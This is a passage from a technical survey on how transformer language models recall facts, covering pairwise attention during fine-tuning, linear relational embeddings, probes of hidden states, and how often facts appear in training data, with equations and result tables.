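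*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives another reason for caution. The transformers in this study were trained on invented sequences that list several attributes of one subject, with tokens that indicate each attribute's type. They could recall the facts but failed when they had to infer the attribute type from bare pairs. Training on text that names the relation was therefore not sufficient here, possibly because the sequences contained several facts each, or because real training does not produce the geometry that the theorem assumes. After fine-tuning on other sequences that required this inference, the models succeeded even on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data.

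### Looking up the relation first

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) analyses what such fine-tuning has to change. The analysis starts with a one-layer transformer whose fixed MLP memory already stores the facts. Given the sum of the vectors for any two members of a triple, this MLP ranks the third highest. For example, it can return Beijing from China and "capital", or "capital" from Japan and Tokyo.

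Each prompt has two example pairs, a third subject and an end marker. The model has to output the relation and then the answer, both of which are in the training data. All embeddings are orthogonal, and every relation maps the same set of subjects one-to-one to the same set of answers. Different relations therefore normally share answers, unlike in the theory of vector addition or in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*.

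The intermediate step is essential for this network. With three subjects and all six possible one-to-one relations, a model that has to answer without this step always assigns the three answers equal scores, so its accuracy can't exceed one third, whatever its attention weights are.

The model can find the relation only if attention preserves which answer goes with which subject. For example, the prompt might be "Anya Princeton Ben Menlo Park" followed by a third person, where each name is one token and the relation is "birth city". If attention gives equal weight to the first four tokens, the MLP receives the sum of their vectors. The prompt "Anya Menlo Park Ben Princeton", for which the relation is "work city", gives the same sum, so the model can't tell the two relations apart.

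Unequal weights solve the problem. Let $v_1$ to $v_4$ be the attention to Anya, Princeton, Ben and Menlo Park. Because the MLP squares its inputs, the relevant parts of the two scores are

$$\text{birth city: } (v_1+v_2)^2 + (v_3+v_4)^2, \qquad \text{work city: } (v_1+v_4)^2 + (v_2+v_3)^2 ,$$

and the difference between them is $2(v_1-v_3)(v_2-v_4)$. If all four weights are 0.25, both scores are 0.5. With weights of 0.4 for Anya and Princeton and 0.1 for Ben and Menlo Park, "birth city" scores 0.68 and "work city" still scores 0.5. Huang and colleagues divide the scores by a temperature before the softmax. At 0.05, a value from one of their experiments, this gap makes "birth city" about 37 times as probable as "work city".

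They call this solution pairwise attention, because the weights are equal within each pair but differ between pairs. For the three-subject case, they prove that gradient descent reaches it in two stages. The model first learns to ignore the third subject and the end marker and to give the first four tokens equal weight. It is then stuck at a saddle point, where the right relation and the swapped one are equally likely. A small random change to the weights breaks the symmetry, and one pair gains attention while the other loses it.

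Once the model has output the relation, it only needs to attend to the third subject, and the MLP returns the answer. The model learns this step much more easily.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for $n$ subjects, the final answers can reach 99% accuracy with a number of training prompts that grows only as a power of $\log n$. The proof requires a temperature of order $1/\log n$ or lower and assumes that no two pairs fit more than one relation, which rules out the ambiguity between capitals and largest cities. In experiments, eight prompts were often enough to find the relation with high accuracy.

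Such a small number of examples is enough because the MLP already stores the facts, and training in the theorem changes only the attention between positions, which reduces to 13 numbers. Training on lists works here but fails for Bu and colleagues because this network has no trainable value matrix in which it could memorize items, and because the training data includes the relation as a separate output.

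| | Bu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Facts before training | In the embeddings | In a fixed MLP |
| Training has to find | The relation's direction | The right attention to each position |
| Successful training text | Single facts with a named relation | Lists of pairs, then the relation and the answer |
| How the answer is found | Adding a relation vector to the subject | Looking up the subject and relation together |

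Huang and colleagues also replaced the constructed MLP with a trained one. They first trained the whole transformer to predict any member of a triple from the other two. Then they froze the MLP and fine-tuned all the attention weights, not only those between positions, on lists of pairs. Pairwise attention appeared again with 8 subjects and 64 relations, and also with three examples per prompt and 512 relations. The only visible difference was that the model also attended to the end marker in the second step. Huang and colleagues suspect that this balances the subject's vector against the relation's.

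This trained MLP is still much closer to the constructed one than to an MLP in a language model. It was trained on every direction of every triple, including predicting the relation's name from a subject and its answer. In ordinary text, "Tokyo" often follows "the capital of Japan", but the word "capital" rarely follows "Japan" and "Tokyo". A language model may therefore store the fact without learning the lookup this solution depends on.

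## The linear representation of facts and what explains it

Several of the experiments above found that a linear map can often recover an answer from the subject's hidden state. The cross-entropy loss does not require this, because the nonlinear layers between the subject and the prediction could also decode an answer that the hidden state encodes nonlinearly. Researchers use "linear" for three different claims, which need to be distinguished before looking for an explanation.

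### A direction, a probe and a map

Take a yes-or-no property of a text, such as being in French or being true. The property corresponds to a direction if there are a vector $w$ and a threshold $c$ such that

$$w^\top h(x) > c \quad \text{exactly when text } x \text{ has the property,}$$

where $h(x)$ is the hidden state. A stronger version adds that moving the hidden state along $w$ makes the model continue as if the property had changed. A truth direction could help to check the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", but it doesn't contain Paris. To find the capital with it, one would have to try out candidate cities one at a time.

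A linear probe for a relation covers all its possible answers. It gives each answer $y$ a vector $w_y$ and a number $c_y$, and for a subject with hidden state $s$ it picks

$$\arg\max_y \; \big(w_y^\top s + c_y\big).$$

The claim is that the probe picks the right answer even for subjects that were not used to fit it. With only two answers, the probe reduces to the direction $w_1 - w_2$. The probe cannot handle capitals, however. If a researcher keeps Poland for testing, no training example has the answer "Warsaw", so the probe cannot learn a vector for it.

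An affine map for the whole relation avoids this problem. Let $F_r(s)$ be the final hidden state from which the model predicts the answer. The relation acts as an affine map if a single matrix and a single vector work for every subject:

$$F_r(s) \approx W_r s + b_r .$$

The model's output embeddings then score the answers, so the map can return "Warsaw" even if none of the examples used to fit it had that answer. Such a map always yields a probe, with $w_y = W_r^\top u_y$ and $c_y = u_y^\top b_r$. A probe does not imply such a map, because it may read information that the model decodes in another way or never uses.

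### Deriving the map from the model

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested the claim about affine maps. They call the map a linear relational embedding (LRE), after an older method that learned a matrix for each relation. They compute the map from the model's derivatives instead of training it.

They hold the text around the subject fixed and treat $F_r$ as a function of the subject's hidden state in a middle layer. Near a reference subject $s_i$, a first-order expansion gives

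$$F_r(s) \approx F_r(s_i) + J_i\,(s - s_i),$$

where the Jacobian $J_i$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $F_r$ at $s_i$. Collecting the terms with $s$ and averaging over eight reference subjects leads to

$$W_r = \operatorname{mean}_i J_i, \qquad b_r = \operatorname{mean}_i \big[F_r(s_i) - J_i s_i\big].$$

In practice, this map responds too weakly to changes in the subject, so Hernandez and colleagues multiply $W_r$ by a constant $\beta$, which is 2.25 for GPT-J. They attribute the problem to layer normalization, which discards the scale of its input. A function that levels off around each subject would have the same effect. For example, if $F(s) = \tanh s$ and two subjects lie at $-1$ and $1$, the slope at both points is 0.42, but the average slope between them is 0.76, which is 1.8 times as large. For real relations, Hernandez and colleagues measured a ratio of about 2.5 for athletes'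 sports and 4.2 for capitals.

The correction substantially affects how often the map matches GPT-J's prediction. With $\beta = 0$, the map gives the same answer for every subject and still matches 17% of the time on average. The match rises to 43% with $\beta = 1$ and to 59% with $\beta = 2.25$.

This match is called faithfulness, and it compares the map's top token with the model's top token. A second measure, causality, uses the map in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, one takes the final state $o'$ of a guitarist and the final state $o$ of Davis, and changes Davis's hidden state by

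$$\Delta s = W_r^{\dagger}\,(o' - o),$$

where $W_r^{\dagger}$ is a low-rank pseudoinverse. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top prediction.

### Sports fit, chief executives do not

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model predicted correctly. In GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. It was 84 to 87% for capitals, depending on the wording of the prompt, and 41 to 46% for people's occupations. For company chief executives, no linear method reached more than 6%, although GPT-J predicted 69 of them correctly. The relations that failed most clearly had people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for a linear code in a single layer.

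Rohweder and colleagues found a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B, using the 28 relations from this dataset whose subjects are named entities:

| Relation | Subjects per answer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | 63.6 | 95% |
| Landmark's continent | 189.4 | 92% |
| Country's capital | 1.0 | 88% |
| Person's occupation | 26.5 | 71% |
| Company's headquarters | 4.1 | 54% |
| Country's currency | 1.3 | 40% |
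| Person's mother | 1.0 | 7% |
| Company's chief executive | 1.0 | 5% |

The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the layer and $\beta$ on the same subjects they used for evaluation. The figure for capitals also depends on only a handful of countries.

In GPT-J, the LRE did better than three simpler approximations that Hernandez and colleagues tried: scoring the subject's hidden state directly, adding one constant vector to it, and fitting a linear regression to eight examples. An LRE that started from the subject's input embedding was also much less faithful, so the map depends on what the early layers add.

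When the relation comes before the subject, as in "The capital of France", the hidden state at "France" might contain Paris only because the model has begun to answer. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues applied their maps to hidden states from prompts that contained only the subject, and the results were similar.

The edits worked better than the predictions. With the best layer and rank for each relation, they produced the intended answer in 81% of cases on average. Relations with high faithfulness also tended to have high causality (a correlation of 0.84). For selected relations, the edit worked about as well as inserting the other subject's hidden state.

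The correct answer can also be recovered from a model's internal representations when the model outputs something else. Hernandez and colleagues stated twice in a prompt that the capital of England is Oslo, then asked for the capital. On such prompts, GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time, but the LRE recovered it from the representation of the subject's last mention in 54% of cases.

### What success on a new subject shows

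It is tempting to conclude from such results that the hidden state for "Poland" already contains Warsaw. For an LRE, this does not follow.

Suppose that the subjects have random vectors and that a later layer stores their capitals in a plain associative memory, $M = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$. A trained probe would fail on subjects absent from its training data, such as Poland, because Poland's random vector contains no information about Warsaw. The LRE would succeed on them because the derivative of $Me$ with respect to $e$ is $M$ at every reference subject. Eight countries are therefore enough to recover all of $M$, including the term for Poland.

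The outcome changes if the later layer uses the sharper keys of the pair lookup, in which the overlap between a stored subject and the current one enters as a third power. With the relation fixed, the derivative at a reference subject $x_i$ is

$$J_i = 3\sum_z u_{f(z)}\,\big(e_z^\top e_{x_i}\big)^2\, e_z^\top .$$

The term for $x_i$ has weight 3. Every other term is multiplied by the square of an overlap, which reduces it to roughly a thousandth of that weight at $d = 1000$. The average of eight such derivatives in effect stores eight facts, and it fails on a ninth country.

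Under geometric storage, the probe and the LRE both work. For a fixed relation, the network that selects one of Anya Briar Forger's three codes is exactly linear around each subject's vector, and $W_r$ picks out one block. The same holds if early layers look up several answers and write them into the hidden state before later layers select one.

| How the model finds the answer | Trained probe on new subjects | LRE on new subjects |
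|---|---|---|
| Random subject vectors, then a linear memory | Fails | Works |
| Random subject vectors, then a lookup with sharper keys | Fails | Fails |
| Answers already in the subject's hidden state, then selection | Works | Works |

A late lookup with sharp keys would produce the results for chief executives, but so would other nonlinear computations. For sports and capitals, the LRE alone cannot distinguish a late linear memory from answers that are already present. The pattern across relations is some evidence against the linear memory. With random keys, such a memory works best for one-to-one relations and worst for relations with few answers, but in OLMo the LRE fits athletes' sports much better than people's mothers. Trained probes test this more directly.

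### Probes tested on other subjects

Ravfogel and colleagues trained such probes on five pretrained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The subjects were 4,610 people, companies, buildings, films and programming languages, and the language model Claude compiled the facts about them. For each relation, the researchers fitted an affine map from the subject's hidden state to the output embedding of the answer's first token. They trained on 80% of the subjects and tested on the rest.

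They measured success by the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer among all tokens. An answer in first place counts as 1 and one in second place as 0.5. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

| Subjects | Input embeddings | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 |
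| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 |

A map between random vectors could not achieve this, as the chance-level readout from small models with frozen embeddings showed. The probes can still use patterns other than stored facts about the individual. A rank-512 map between vectors of 4,096 numbers has about four million weights, and for people there were only about 700 training subjects. Testing on other subjects prevents the probe from scoring well by memorizing names, but the words in a name can still reveal the answer, which is probably why the input embeddings do so well. The gain from the input embeddings to the best layer is therefore more informative than the best score, and this gain is small for programming languages.

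Some of the prompts also name the relation before the subject, as in "The century in which" followed by a person's name. For these prompts, the early layers could have looked up the answer from the subject and relation together. Hernandez and colleagues' results with subject-only prompts make this unlikely as a general explanation, but those results come from other models and a different kind of map.

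To rule out errors in the generated facts, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that aligns Wikipedia text with Wikidata. They kept only facts for which the model ranked the right answer among its top three predictions. The probes put the right token first in 53 to 55% of cases, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

For a large share of facts, the subject's hidden state contains the answer in linear form. The higher scores in later layers suggest that early layers put much of it there, but it is less clear where the scores peak. Ravfogel and colleagues place the peak roughly 50 to 80% of the way through the network, yet the last layer did best in 11 of their 25 combinations of model and subject type. They also call the evidence from pretrained models correlational, because they did not test whether the models use the information the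 probes detect.

### Biographies that make the employer readable

Whether a linear classifier can read an answer from a model's hidden state depends on the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and probed them before any training on questions. They took the last layer's hidden state at six positions, each just before one of the six attributes, and trained a linear classifier to predict every attribute from every position. The method is only nearly linear because it also makes a small rank-2 change to the input embeddings.

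The first position is the most informative, since the biography has given the name but no attribute yet. The table shows how often the probe predicted the first token of the birth city and of the employer from this position. The last column repeats how many questions about held-out people the models answered after fine-tuning.

| Biographies | Birth city readable | Employer readable | Questions answered |
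|---|---|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 5.9% | about 2% | 9.7% |
| One per person, one random order | 19.2% | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 44.6% | 5.5% | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 58.0% | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 100% | 99.9% | 96.6% |

When the model was trained on one biography per person, with the facts in a fixed order, the probe could read the employer only at the token just before it, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. This is direct evidence that the model uses the shortcut through Anya's birth date and city.

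The second row has higher probe accuracy than the first despite lower recall, mostly because shuffling changes the text before the first position. After shuffling, the employer is the first attribute for about a sixth of the people, so for them that text already ends in something like "had a professional role at". The probe can then read the employer easily, which by itself would give an accuracy of about 17%. Very little of the accuracy is left to come from the model linking the employer to the name alone.

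Another dataset shows that these links can be local to a pair of attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li always put the birth date before the birth city, the university before the subject of study and the employer before the work city, but shuffled the order of the three pairs. Even with varied wording, the probe read the second attribute of a pair much better once the text had given the first.

The models in the table differ only in their training text, so the table is good evidence that rewording and shuffling make answers readable at the name. It is weaker evidence that linear readability makes later recall possible. A model that links the employer to the name gains linear readability and recall together, and the experiment includes no model with such a link in a nonlinear form.

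### Frequent pairs

In ordinary pretraining data, some facts appear far more often than others. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that relations have stronger linear representations when their subjects and answers occur together more often. This correlation held in all phases of pretraining, so it does not depend on how capable the model is. Linearity also correlated with accuracy when the prompt included examples of the relation.

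Rohweder and colleagues counted the documents in OLMo's training data that mention both the subject and the answer. Across the 28 relations, this count had a correlation of 0.46 with LRE faithfulness. The frequency of the answer alone had a slightly higher correlation, 0.57, and the frequency of the subject hardly correlated with it. These exploratory counts match exact names anywhere in a document, so they include many documents that never state the fact.

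Pairs that appear often probably appear in more wordings and more positions relative to other facts, so frequency in real text could be a proxy for the augmentation that Allen-Zhu and Li controlled directly. Separating the two would require repeating some facts in identical sentences and others in varied ones, then comparing their LREs.

### How gradients could produce linear codes

A short calculation connects these findings. Suppose that the layers after the subject already act roughly like $W_r s + b_r$. When the model has to predict answer $a$ for relation $r$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the subject's hidden state is

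$$\nabla_s L = W_r^\top\Big(\sum_k p_k u_k - u_a\Big).$$

Gradient descent changes the embeddings and early layers so that the hidden state moves in the opposite direction, towards $W_r^\top u_a$. If one ignores the terms for wrong answers, training on many texts about the same subject builds up a sum over its relations,

$$s \approx \sum_r \alpha_r\, W_r^\top u_{a_r},$$

where $\alpha_r$ reflects how often and how strongly training has linked the subject to its answer for relation $r$. Applying $W_r$ to this vector adds $\alpha_r\|W_r^\top u_{a_r}\|^2$ to the score of the right answer, which is never negative. The subject's other facts add interference, which stays small if different relations use nearly orthogonal parts of the hidden state.

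This has the same form as the embeddings in geometric storage, with relations as the keys. It fits the link with co-occurrence, since $\alpha_r$ grows each time the model has to predict the answer from the subject. It also fits the biographies. If the model predicts Anya's employer from her birth date, the correction goes mainly to the date's tokens, and $\alpha_r$ at her name stays close to zero.

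Ravfogel and colleagues give a similar explanation for their small one-layer language model, where the probes' accuracy fell from 71% on the input embeddings to 52% on the layer's output. They argue that gradients from the answer's position reach the subject's embedding through attention, whereas the layer's output at the subject is used to predict the next word. Hernandez and colleagues suggest a similar conflict in GPT-J. For the sports that athletes play, faithfulness fell sharply after layer 17, but it kept improving when the answer came directly after the subject in the prompt.

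The calculation assumes that the later layers are already close to linear, so it explains how new subjects come to fit an existing linear map better than where that map came from. The map may arise because all subjects share the later layers. A single map for all athletes needs far fewer weights than a separate rule for each, provided that the early layers produce hidden states in the right form.

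Linearity may also depend less on chance details of training than this suggests. Rohweder and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Marconato and colleagues that, under suitable conditions, a relation is linear either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none. But they also cite measurements by Valer and colleagues (2026) in which the linearity of a relation varied between models, layers and phrasings.

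### Predicting linearity without the relation

If the subject's hidden state already contains the answer, it should be possible to tell how linear a relation is without mentioning the relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with their "entity lens", the readout that had found many cities' countries but few people's mothers. It averages the Jacobians of other subjects of the same type in the neutral prompt "is known for" and applies the average to a new subject's hidden state. The lens doesn't use the relation's wording or any answers.

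For each relation, they recorded how highly the lens ranked the answer the model gives when asked. The typical rank was about 7 for capitals and 17 for athletes' sports, but about 15,000 for mothers and 32,000 for chief executives. Across the 28 relations, the ranks predicted LRE faithfulness with a correlation of 0.74, well above the correlation for any of the frequency counts.

They explain this by salience, meaning how readily the subject evokes the answer. To check this, they let the model write freely about each subject. The country appeared in 96% of the texts about cities, the capital in 29% of the texts about countries, and the mother in 10% of the texts about people. Across 14 relations, these shares correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens ranked the true answer among its top five tokens.

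This supports the view that early layers gather facts about the subject and later layers select from them. The third row of the earlier table of predictions would apply to salient facts such as a city's country. Facts such as a person's mother would have to be recalled in another way, which the lens does not reveal.

The correlation varies with the model and the details of the measurement. It was only 0.42 before the researchers corrected a tokenization error in two relations about presidents. In six other models, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, and in two of them, scoring the subject's hidden state directly with the output embeddings worked better. For Qwen3-8B, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the neutral prompt. The lens also predicts relations much better than individual facts. Within a relation, the correlation between the lens's and the LRE's ranks for an answer was typically only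 0.24.

### The answer or only its category

Faithfulness can be high because a relation has few possible answers. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo for people's universities, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and an LRE that returns this token counts as faithful without identifying any university. The relation between names and genders has a similar problem, because it has only two answers. For both relations, faithfulness was more than 25 percentage points higher than the lens predicted. This problem doesn't apply to capitals, since each country has its own.

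The scoring also makes some relations look less linear than they are, because the hidden state at the end of a name may represent the wrong person or thing. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top token was a fragment of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for work on whistleblowing.

The constant $b_r$ can supply the category of the answer, so leaving it out shows how well the matrix works alone. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) tested this on GPT-J. For relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, faithfulness fell only from 95% to 90%. For the other relations, which included encyclopedic facts and word meanings, it fell from 61% to 40%. When Llama-7B was asked for the colours of things in several languages, the full map reached 70%, the matrix alone reached 19%, and adding the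 constant to the subject's hidden state reached 45%. So for many facts, a good part of an LRE's success comes from the constant, which is the same for every subject.

Rohweder and colleagues separated the parts of the map more precisely, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia. They computed one LRE for capitals and one for largest cities, and each was correct for 12 of the 22 countries. Combining the constant for capitals with the subject-dependent part for largest cities still gave the correct capital for 12 countries. The opposite combination gave the correct largest city for 8. The constant alone gave no correct answers, and neither did the constant combined with a vector for the wrong country. The constant seems to contribute "a capital" and the subject-dependent part "something Australian".

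This is close to vote counting. The score of an answer $y$ under an LRE is

$$\beta\, u_y^\top W_r s + u_y^\top b_r ,$$

and if $W_r$ is nearly the same for all relations, the first term is the subject's vote and the second is the relation's vote. Such a map cannot give the right birth and work cities for both Anya and Ben. Only a matrix that differs between the relations can do that.

The experiment with capitals does not show whether real LREs have this ability, because none of the 22 capitals is the largest city of another country on the list, so vote counting is enough. The LREs for mothers and fathers cannot test it either, because they almost never give the right name. A better test would swap the matrices of the LREs for two relations that share their answers, such as people's birth cities and work cities. If the answers stay the same, the matrices contain little information about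 the relation, and the model must distinguish the two cities in some other way.
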